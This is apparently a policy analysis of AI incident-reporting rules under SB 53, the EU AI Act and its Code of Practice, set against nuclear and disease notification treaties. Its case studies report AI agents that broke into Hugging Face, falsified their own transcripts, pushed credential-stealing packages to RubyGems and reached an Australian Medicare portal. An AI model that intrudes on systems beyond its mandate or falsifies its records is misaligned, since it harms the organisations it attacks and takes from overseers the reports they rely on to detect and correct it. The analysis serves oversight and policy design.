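| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights law, by a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | National market surveillance authorities | EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
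| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty already in force |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of its four triggers require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, as a California State Assembly analysis of the bill confirms. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

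The remaining trigger doesn't require harm, and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that developers can't judge that with confidence. This trigger therefore isn't mechanical, because developers have to forecast risk to apply it.

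New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has to report under it yet.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. The law firm Freshfields explains that Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Those providers must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed its high-risk duties by more than a year.

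Both EU duties depend on the same definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted for general-purpose models. LawAI thinks "harm to property" here probably means damage to physical objects. If so, an AI agent could break into a company's servers and copy everything on them without causing a serious incident. The Commission has tried to cover such cases by stating in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count too. The Code of Practice contains similar wording, but neither document binds a company or a court.

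### A stress test of the triggers

Better wording might solve some of these problems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which incidents a country should escalate beyond its borders. Its framework is the closest thing in this literature to a trigger for states.

The assessment has eight questions, chosen from 27 candidates. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident, and whether it falls in an excluded field such as military use. The assessor then checks a short list of conditions that call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the copying of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Global health rules similarly require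 states to report a few diseases in every case. If none of these conditions applies, the assessor asks whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it can spread across borders, and whether any of it is irreversible. The final question is whether a near miss revealed a weakness that others should know about.

There are three possible outcomes: escalating the incident, which mobilises an international response; sending an alert, which shares information or offers help; or discarding the incident. Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the answer changed.

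Five incidents led to escalation: an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent, a flood of sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting.

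In three of the five escalated cases, a state was behind or linked to the operation. A government won't send a notice about its own covert campaign, whatever the trigger, so a disclosure rule between rival states can help only with accidents and the acts of private groups. Gomez and colleagues let each jurisdiction decide what to exclude, but they discarded the Israeli case as out of scope because it involved military use. A treaty with the same exclusion would leave out the accidents most likely to start a war.

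They also decided against asking about intent, because responders can rarely establish it early on. This suits rivals because one can send a notice while both are still working out whether an intrusion was deliberate.

#### Why triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace most failures to a chain that runs from data to definitions to triggers. A threshold is usable only once someone has collected the relevant data and there is an agreed definition to compare it with. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event in those figures could set off a trigger. A regulator could set a trigger for a rise above the normal level, but it would first need continuous figures from several companies and an agreed measure of psychological harm.

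Current rules miss some incidents for four reasons. Rules triggered only by confirmed harm miss thefts of model weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does afterwards. Rules applied to one incident at a time miss damage that accumulates from many small events. Some thresholds depend on legal questions that nobody can settle quickly, such as whether an incident breached duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. And rules designed for sudden events miss persistent conditions, such as the signs of risk among ChatGPT users.

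The April 2026 version of the paper contains only three of these patterns, as does the summary by Gomez and Machado (2026) in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. The later version, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treats persistent conditions as a separate pattern. This change matters little for a rule about escaped agents, since an escape is a sudden event.

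The paper mistakenly places SB 53's reporting duty in section 1107 of California's Labor Code. The act did add that section, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but it belongs to a chapter that protects whistleblowers. The definition of a critical safety incident that governs reporting is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as LawAI notes. The paper is right that thefts and escapes don't count until somebody is hurt. But the deception trigger requires no harm, so the paper's complaint that the triggers wait for confirmed harm applies to three of SB 53's four. The paper also says that no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses, though the deception trigger comes close to being an exception.

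The stress test can't show how often real rules miss incidents. It covered only ten cases, and there was no independent standard for which of them deserved escalation. "Under-detection" here means missing incidents that this framework would catch, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Their explanation of why developers are poor triggers is more persuasive than the tally. Developers are usually the only people who can see a hazard before it does damage, but they have the least reason to report it.

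### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents had been working on an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and some had falsified their transcripts.

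Every deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows, so none could start running before 20 July. Hugging Face had by then known of the break-in for at least four days, but it had no duty under any of these rules, because they bind companies that build or supply AI, not those that an AI attacks. It could have volunteered a report in California, where SB 53 lets members of the public as well as developers report incidents, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act.

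Even after OpenAI knew, California's triggers probably didn't apply. The intrusion caused no known death or injury and no known loss approaching $1 billion. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the falsified transcripts met the deception trigger. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception of the developer, which favours reporting. But someone would also have had to decide that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that it's uncertain whether the main model was large enough to be a frontier model under the act, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation went into it. If a trigger did apply, the report was due by 4 August.

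If New York's law had been in force and its trigger had been met, the reporting deadline would have been 23 July. Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply because the agents were not a high-risk system under the EU's definition.

The Code of Practice fits better. It asks signatories, including OpenAI, to report within five days if their model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. LawAI argues that it had a duty to, but the argument has several steps. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The AI Act may apply only to models on the EU market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was "not intended for public release".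 But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the internal model had acted alone, the EU might have had no clear right to a report.

OpenAI's behaviour in an earlier case suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. OpenAI did give notice of the later attack, although both attacks hit shared software platforms and the legal text was the same. A foreign government that took the silence in May as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

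If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and a treaty had required Washington to notify Beijing within 24 hours of detection, Beijing would have learned of an attack by 16 July at the latest and received a notice on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The notice would still have been valuable as an explanation, but it would have come too late to serve as a warning. For several days, the absence of a notice would have meant only that OpenAI hadn't checked its own agents yet.

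One remedy is to let the attacked state activate the trigger too, so that the process can start with whichever state notices the incident first. If the attacked state reports an unexplained intrusion with certain features, the other state would have to make its developers search their records and reply by a fixed date, even if they found nothing. But the attacked state would have to reveal that it had detected an intrusion, which an intelligence service might not want to do.

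### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it.

California's triggers do not fire here, again because access to records injures nobody. If they had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. A report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI learned of the breach on or after 26 August. New York's 72 hours would have run out on 3 September even if OpenAI discovered the breach as late as 31 August.

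Under the Code of Practice, the breach raises the same questions of scope as the Hugging Face incident, and whether it was "serious" depends partly on what the agent did inside the portal. If the Code required OpenAI to report the breach, the five days for doing so ended on 5 September at the latest. According to LawAI, OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office.

Even if companies had complied fully with all four rules, the Australian government would have received no report, because the rules send reports to authorities in California, New York and the EU. California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but LawAI's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign government. The AI Act allows EU regulators to share what they learn with American counterparts, but neither group was the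 victim. Australia found out because OpenAI chose to tell it, so this was a discretionary warning from a company.

For two months, neither the company nor the government knew about the intrusion, so any rule that depends on detection would not have fired. A shorter deadline would have cut some of the delay in August, but none of it in June or July. The framework of Gomez and colleagues would have called for immediate escalation because the agent was outside its developer's control, but that escalation could not have begun before August.

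In September, California's governor called for recommendations on the state's AI safety law in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted companies to report a range of loss-of-control incidents. The resulting proposals would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals have no force unless the legislature acts. Legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

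The wider definition is the more important of these two changes, because a 48-hour limit for reporting incidents that involve death or injury would have left both intrusions unreported. LawAI proposes to make several events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. These include an autonomous cyberattack by a model and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and they would be close to mechanical triggers. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, whatever their size, and require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

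### Choosing the threshold

A trigger that fires before anyone has confirmed harm will often be wrong, especially if serious incidents are rare.

Take 10,000 suspicious events, such as strange traffic leaving a data centre, and suppose that 200 of them (2 percent) are serious. A detector catches 90 percent of the serious ones, which is 180. It also raises false alarms for 5 percent of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is 490. If every detection triggers a notice, the receiver gets 670 notices, of which 180 are right. By Bayes' rule,

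P(serious | notice) = 180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27 percent.

Nearly three out of four notices from this seemingly excellent detector are therefore wrong. Its false alarm rate is low, but harmless events outnumber serious ones 49 to 1.

If a second, independent check with the same error rates examines the 670 detections, it confirms 162 of the 180 serious events and about 25 of the 490 harmless ones. Notices that pass both checks are therefore right 87 percent of the time. But requiring both checks catches only 81 percent of serious events, because each check misses some. The sender could instead run both checks on everything and send a notice if either is positive. That would catch nearly all serious events, but false alarms would far outnumber them.

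| Notice goes out when | Serious events caught | Notices per 10,000 events | Notices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check is positive | 90% | 670 | 27% |
| Both checks are positive | 81% | 187 | 87% |
| Either check is positive | 99% | 1,154 | 17% |

At the action thresholds used earlier, one positive check justifies looking through some logs (a 10 percent threshold) but not disconnecting data centres (a 50 percent threshold). Two positive checks justify both actions.

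Independent checks are also hard to get. If both checks rely on the same logs, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the second check still confirms 90 percent of the serious events but repeats half of the first one's false alarms. It then confirms 245 harmless events instead of 25, and only 40 percent of the confirmed notices are right. Falsified transcripts, like those in the Hugging Face case, could also make both checks miss the same serious event.

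### A provisional notice, then a confirmed one

The sender can get both speed and reliability by issuing a provisional notice when the first check is positive, then confirming or withdrawing it after the second.

The value of a provisional notice depends on how much damage occurs while the receiver waits for confirmation. Suppose that checking logs costs the receiver 5 and, if done at once, prevents damage of 50 from a serious event. A receiver that responds to all 670 provisional notices spends 3,350 and prevents damage of 9,000, for a net gain of 5,650. If it responds only to the 187 confirmed notices, and the delay does no harm, it spends about 930 and prevents 8,100, for a larger net gain of about 7,170. So the receiver should wait for confirmation if the hazard is slow, but respond to provisional notices if waiting would allow more than about 19 percent of the preventable damage to happen.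 The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, and an agent that spreads at that speed could do most of its damage while investigators were still arranging the second check.

The provisional notice also gives the receiver a reason to search its own networks, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. The sender's agents probably couldn't falsify the evidence it finds there. Between rivals, this may be the most credible second check available, because the receiver doesn't have to trust the sender's investigators. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim saw the intrusion before the developer did.

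The EU's rules already work in stages. Under Article 73, a company may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also describes a two-stage procedure. The Code of Practice asks for an initial report, then updates, then a final report. SB 53 requires only one report, with the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. LawAI objects that later amendments are optional and that the Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up.

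A provisional notice should reflect how little the sender knows. It could give the time, the type of system that the agent entered, and the trigger's error rate, without assigning blame. If 73 percent of these notices then turn out to be false alarms, as the sender said they would, the sender has kept its word. This approach is compatible with the suggestion in the forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* that governments use a prearranged technical channel before they publicly attribute an incident with a plausible foreign connection.

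A withdrawal shouldn't fully reassure the receiver, either. Of the roughly 483 provisional notices that the second check fails to confirm, 18 concern serious events. A withdrawn notice therefore has a 3.7 percent chance of having been right, nearly twice the 2 percent chance before anyone checked. The receiver can reasonably stop its emergency measures but keep the logs.

The staged system gives an untrustworthy sender a new way to mislead its rival, through how it follows up provisional notices. A sender that wants to alarm its rival will publish any confirmation and let the other notices lapse, which is the selective disclosure that Dai and colleagues analysed. A sender that wants calm will withdraw notices quickly and confirm them slowly. A treaty can limit both practices by setting a date on which the sender must confirm or withdraw every provisional notice and give the evidence for its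 decision. If the investigators still don't know, the sender would have to report that on the same date and name the next date.

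## Have states kept treaty duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks?

A 1986 treaty requires governments to report nuclear accidents to one another. Since June 2007, the International Health Regulations (2005) have required them to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could spread abroad. Both agreements specify which events must be reported, but they leave the government of the country where an event happened to decide whether it qualifies.

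### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Governments then drafted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and opened it for signature five months after the explosion.

Article 1 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets three conditions for the duty to report. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control. It must release radioactive material, or be likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, transport, and power sources on spacecraft. Article 2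 then requires the state to notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The treaty sets no radiation level for "significance" and no number of hours for "forthwith". So a government that does not want to report an accident can deny that it happened, or admit it and claim that the release was too small to matter abroad.

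Article 3 adds that states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents. This lets a government warn its neighbours without conceding that it had to. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would also report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the mandatory list leaves out. A treaty on AI incidents that excluded military systems could include a similar clause so that states could still report incidents involving those systems.

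Japan met its treaty duty to report the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Its nuclear regulator told the IAEA about the emergency on 11 March 2011, the day a tsunami disabled the plant. Japan was slower to assess the severity, first rating the accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale and taking a month to raise it to 7. The prompt notice is weak evidence that the treaty made Japan report, though, because Japan could hardly have hidden the accident. The earthquake was world news within minutes, and television cameras filmed the explosions at the plant.

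### The ruthenium cloud

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA's emergency centre asked the European networks for their readings, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*.

Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues assembled about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of material that had settled on the ground in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* counted 176 stations in 29 countries. Concentrations ranged from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre of air. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so the highest reading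 meant roughly one decay every seven seconds in a cubic metre, which is harmless.

Romania was a suspect because it had some of the highest readings, but the ruthenium had come from further east. Romanian stations sampled the air several times a day, while most European stations reported weekly, and Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* describes how the Romanian data showed a short-lived plume crossing the country from east to west between 29 September and 3 October. Masson and colleagues also ruled out a crashed satellite and concluded that the source was a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex in Russia's Chelyabinsk region. A later analysis, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, cites an estimate of 250 trillion becquerels for the whole release, probably the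 largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing.

Russian agencies contradicted one another about the ruthenium. The state nuclear corporation Rosatom attributed it to natural background radiation. Russia's weather service then reported 986 times the normal level in Chelyabinsk region, according to The Moscow Times' *Contradictory Radiation Reports Flag Russian Nuclear Plant*. The nuclear regulator inspected Mayak and said it had found no violations, according to The Moscow Times' *Amid Radiation Scare, Russian Atomic Agency Finds ‘No Violations’*. The environmental group Bellona reported that a regional minister thought it suspicious that the finding came from France, which has a reprocessing plant that competes with Mayak. He treated a foreign measurement as a rival's self-interested warning, and a government might respond similarly to a foreign claim that one of its AI agents had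 escaped.

An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences convened an international commission, which found that it had too little information to confirm any of the suggested causes. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission reached no joint conclusion and kept its own view of where the cloud came from. Russia has repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has accepted responsibility.

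If the source was Mayak, it is unclear whether Russia broke the Convention. The plant is a type of facility the Convention covers, but Russia could have admitted the accident and still argued that it had no duty to report it, because the harmless readings abroad showed that the release was never significant for another state. That argument isn't conclusive, since Article 1 also covers a release that "may" become significant, and officials at the site of a leak can't know how far it will travel. Nobody outside Russia has the plant's records to settle the point. Russia could also have reported the release under Article 3 without admitting a duty to do so, but it didn't.

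Foreign governments learned from the measurements that something had happened, roughly where, and that their people were safe, but not what had gone wrong or whether it could happen again. A disclosure rule is meant to provide that information too.

### From a list of diseases to four questions

The 1969 version of the international health regulations eventually covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. This short list left little room for argument about what states had to report, but it excluded every new disease. On 11 February 2003 China reported 300 cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) to the WHO, and it later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The regulations had given China no specific duty to report SARS during those 87 days, because the disease wasn't on the list.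 SARS went on to infect more than 8,000 people in 29 countries.

The 2005 revision kept a short list and added a test for everything else. The test is in Annex 2, a one-page flow chart that the WHO calls a decision instrument. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS requires a notice whatever the circumstances. For a second list, which includes cholera, plague, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other event that might concern other countries, officials have to answer four questions:

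1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier and colleagues, 2007) makes clear that the 24 hours begin when officials finish their assessment, not when a doctor sees the first patient. Under the regulations, states should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government can take three days in total and still be on time.

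To answer the last question, officials must predict whether other countries will penalise theirs. This is an odd test, because a more likely penalty strengthens the duty to report but also makes officials more tempted to stay quiet.

### Would two officials give the same answer?

Every state has an office, called its national focal point, that the WHO must be able to reach at any hour. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) sent 193 of these offices short descriptions of ten fictitious events and asked which they would report. Of these offices, 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

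The focal points mostly agreed on six of the events, with a median of 80 percent choosing to notify. They split almost evenly on the other four, with a median of 55 percent choosing the more popular answer. Two offices picked at random would agree about such an event roughly half the time, no more often than by chance. They disagreed, for example, about a moderate rise in dengue cases and about whether a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic still counted as "unusual". A state whose own analysts would have reported an event may mistake a rival's honest difference of judgement for concealment.

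One of the ten was a case of wild polio, which needs no judgement at all. Even there, at least 9 percent of the focal points failed to say that they would notify. (The survey made them answer the four questions for polio too, which may have confused some of them.)

The focal points also treated the two-yes rule as advice, and almost two thirds of them ignored it at least once. Over the nine events to which the rule applied, their answers met the test 71 percent of the time, but they called the event notifiable only 66 percent of the time. Setting the regulations aside, they personally favoured a notice 62 percent of the time. The rule therefore seems to have led them to call a few more events notifiable than they otherwise would have, but fewer than it required.

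Officials who overrode the two-yes rule were often right, and strict obedience would have made the results worse. The median focal point recognised four of the five events that the experts wanted reported, and correctly left out two of the four that they didn't. If everyone had applied the rule to the letter, they would have correctly left out only one of those four, with no significant gain in recognising the events that should be reported.

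*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the instrument without involving officials. One investigator mechanically applied its questions to 175 outbreaks and other disease events from past decades, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

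| | Of international concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions call for a notice | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Questions do not | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The trigger caught 96 percent of the events that mattered, but it also flagged 62 percent of those that did not. If states applied Annex 2 faithfully, then by Bayes' rule a notice would raise the probability that an event matters from 26 percent to only 35 percent, while the absence of a notice would lower it to 4 percent. Silence would therefore be much more informative than a notice. A receiver that acts only at a probability of 50 percent or more would ignore every notice. The system can tolerate this because the WHO first responds to a notice only by looking into it. Real notices would probably be right more often, since officials would never apply the questions to many of those 80 events.

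Both studies tested what people would do in paper exercises. Haustein and colleagues quote a WHO audit which found that focal points "are not yet a major source of early information to WHO on events". Because the instrument picks out the right events, Haustein and colleagues suspect that weak surveillance, poor communication or politics inside governments obstructs reporting.

In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012), Anema, Druyts and colleagues found some of those obstacles in a survey of 133 focal points. Although 89 percent thought the 24-hour limit reasonable, 40 percent needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could notify the WHO. 31 percent feared that early contact with a neighbouring country's focal point would alarm its government, and 22 percent feared it would lead to needless trade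 or travel restrictions. Local governments can also resist reporting. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a field epidemiologist recalled a cholera outbreak that a municipality didn't want to declare because it depended on tourism.

### Did outbreaks come to light sooner?

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) measured how quickly 281 WHO-confirmed outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 were discovered and made public. The median times were 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication, and both improved by 6 or 7 percent a year.

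*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data to 347 outbreaks and compared those before and after June 2007, when the new regulations took effect. An undiscovered outbreak was 84 percent more likely to be discovered on any given day after that date than before it. Kluberg and colleagues misread this as an 84 percent reduction in delay. If the daily chance of discovery were constant, the average delay would fall by 46 percent. The daily likelihood of public communication rose by 18 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

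Even the gain in discovery may have had little to do with the regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues tried other years as the dividing line between before and after, the improvement was largest for 2005, two years before the rules applied. The recent experience of SARS and the spread of internet use could explain this. But states also adopted the new text in 2005, and some may have begun to prepare at once.

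The difference between discovery and communication matters more for a disclosure rule, because discovering an outbreak depends mostly on clinics and laboratories, and communicating it also depends on someone being willing to report it.

| Outbreaks, 1996–2014 | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
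| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 |

Outbreaks were discovered a week sooner but became public more than a week later in the least democratic quarter than in the most democratic one. Concealment would produce this pattern, but Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four quarters, and the margins of error overlap. They also counted a patient's first hospital visit as discovery, though the government may not have known about the outbreak by then.

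Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tried to separate the two explanations, again using outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and found that both unwillingness and inability delay reports. States have good reason to be unwilling. About a quarter of all countries imposed trade or travel barriers in response to H1N1 influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, although the WHO considers that such barriers add little protection. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014) that reporting can also benefit a state by bringing medical help and vaccines. A state that reported losing control of an AI agent would have less reason to expect a rival to send help in return.

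These studies measure when the public learned of an outbreak, so they don't directly show whether states met their duty to notify the WHO, which they may do earlier and in confidence. The studies also leave out outbreaks that never became public. The early reporting of COVID-19 is still disputed. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pandemic brought states' adherence to the regulations under review.

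### When others can break the silence

Under the 2005 regulations, the WHO may act on news reports, rumours, or messages from doctors without waiting for a government to report, and ask the state concerned to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. According to a WHO brief, states must also report evidence of dangers outside their own territory within 24 hours, such as the arrival of an infected traveller. The country that receives the first exported case can therefore start the process. An attacked state could do much the same if an AI treaty let it demand a search of the other side's records.

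*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) traced who first made 266 outbreaks public between 1996 and 2009. Sources outside government were first in 39 percent of cases. Their median delay was 23 days, compared with 33 for governments, but the difference almost disappeared once the study adjusted for region and period. Governments got faster over those years, perhaps because they expected someone else to speak first, though the data can't show why.

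Baker and Fidler argued in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) that the WHO's access to such sources makes hiding an outbreak less attractive. A hypothetical example shows by how much. Suppose that an honest report costs a state 100 in lost trade. If it hides the outbreak and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses the same 100 plus another 50 because nobody trusts its later assurances. Hiding then costs 150 times the probability of exposure, so it pays only while that probability is below two thirds. With L for the cost of reporting and K for the extra cost of exposure, the dividing line is

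L/(L + K).

If other countries agreed to milder trade barriers and L fell to 50, the line would drop to one half. A higher K also lowers the line. A request for verification probably raises K, because a government that answered "no" to a direct question looks worse later than one that said nothing.

However, exposure pushes a state to report an accident only if others can trace the accident to that state. Countries across Europe detected the ruthenium cloud within days, but Russia never had to admit responsibility because it could keep disputing the source. A state could easily dispute the source of an intrusion by an AI agent in the same way.

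Outside sources can also make a duty effective when officials often break it. In the hazard game where the sender wants calm, the rival starts with a prior of 0.6 that there is a hazard and takes precautions at 0.5. If officials report only 20 percent of hazards, 100 weeks contain 48 hidden hazards and 40 safe weeks, so the rival takes precautions even when it hears nothing. The result is the same if there is no duty and outsiders expose 20 percent of hazards. But if officials report 20 percent and outsiders expose 20 percent of the rest, about 38 hazards remain hidden. That is slightly fewer than the 40 safe weeks, so the rival no longer takes precautions when it hears nothing.

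Reporting duties and alert outsiders help only after someone has noticed the event. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reconstructed the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic and found that more urgent testing might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States.

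### Leaving the rule

States can also opt out of duties they dislike. In June 2024, WHO members adopted amendments to the health regulations, which created, among other things, a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. Many proposals in the negotiations dealt with weak surveillance and the fear of trade and travel restrictions, according to Think Global Health. Amendments bind every state that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected these in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty. Italy also rejected them.

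A state that rejects an amendment is still bound by the older duties. Leaving the WHO is a bigger step. The United States gave a year's notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026, and Argentina announced that it would follow. But Haustein and colleagues note that some parties to the regulations don't belong to the WHO, so a state that leaves may still intend to report outbreaks.

These departures carried little penalty, and they came from general objections to the WHO rather than a wish to hide a particular outbreak. An open departure is also less of a problem for a rival trying to interpret silence than a state that stays in a treaty and doesn't report, because the rival knows when the state left and can revise its estimates. Russia stayed in the nuclear convention in 2017. It had no need to leave, because its duty to report depended on facts that only Russia could confirm.

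A treaty duty to report gives each government an office that other states can contact, a set of questions to work through, and a reason to report some events that officials would otherwise have let pass. It also gives other states the right to ask. But the record contains no good evidence that the duty by itself makes a government volunteer embarrassing news that it could plausibly keep secret. A rival that hears nothing should therefore judge whether an incident has occurred mainly by how likely it would have been to learn of one some other way.

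## Do automatic data feeds and routine notices hold up better than a duty to report?

An official who has to judge whether an accident was "significant" can always decide that it wasn't. Some arrangements between rivals leave much less to judgement. Instruments can send readings abroad without anyone deciding to report, or a government can announce every event of one clearly defined kind, including routine ones. Both arrangements have long records, and the revealing cases are those in which a government would rather have kept quiet.

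### Sensors that Russia runs itself

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. The organisation set up to run it, the CTBTO in Vienna, operates a worldwide monitoring network anyway. According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), 80 of the network's stations test the air for radioactive particles, and their data are open to all 184 signatories.

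Russia hosts and operates seven of these stations, as Reuters noted in *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Their readings go to Vienna without needing Moscow's approval, but someone in Russia can still stop them by switching off an instrument or cutting its link.

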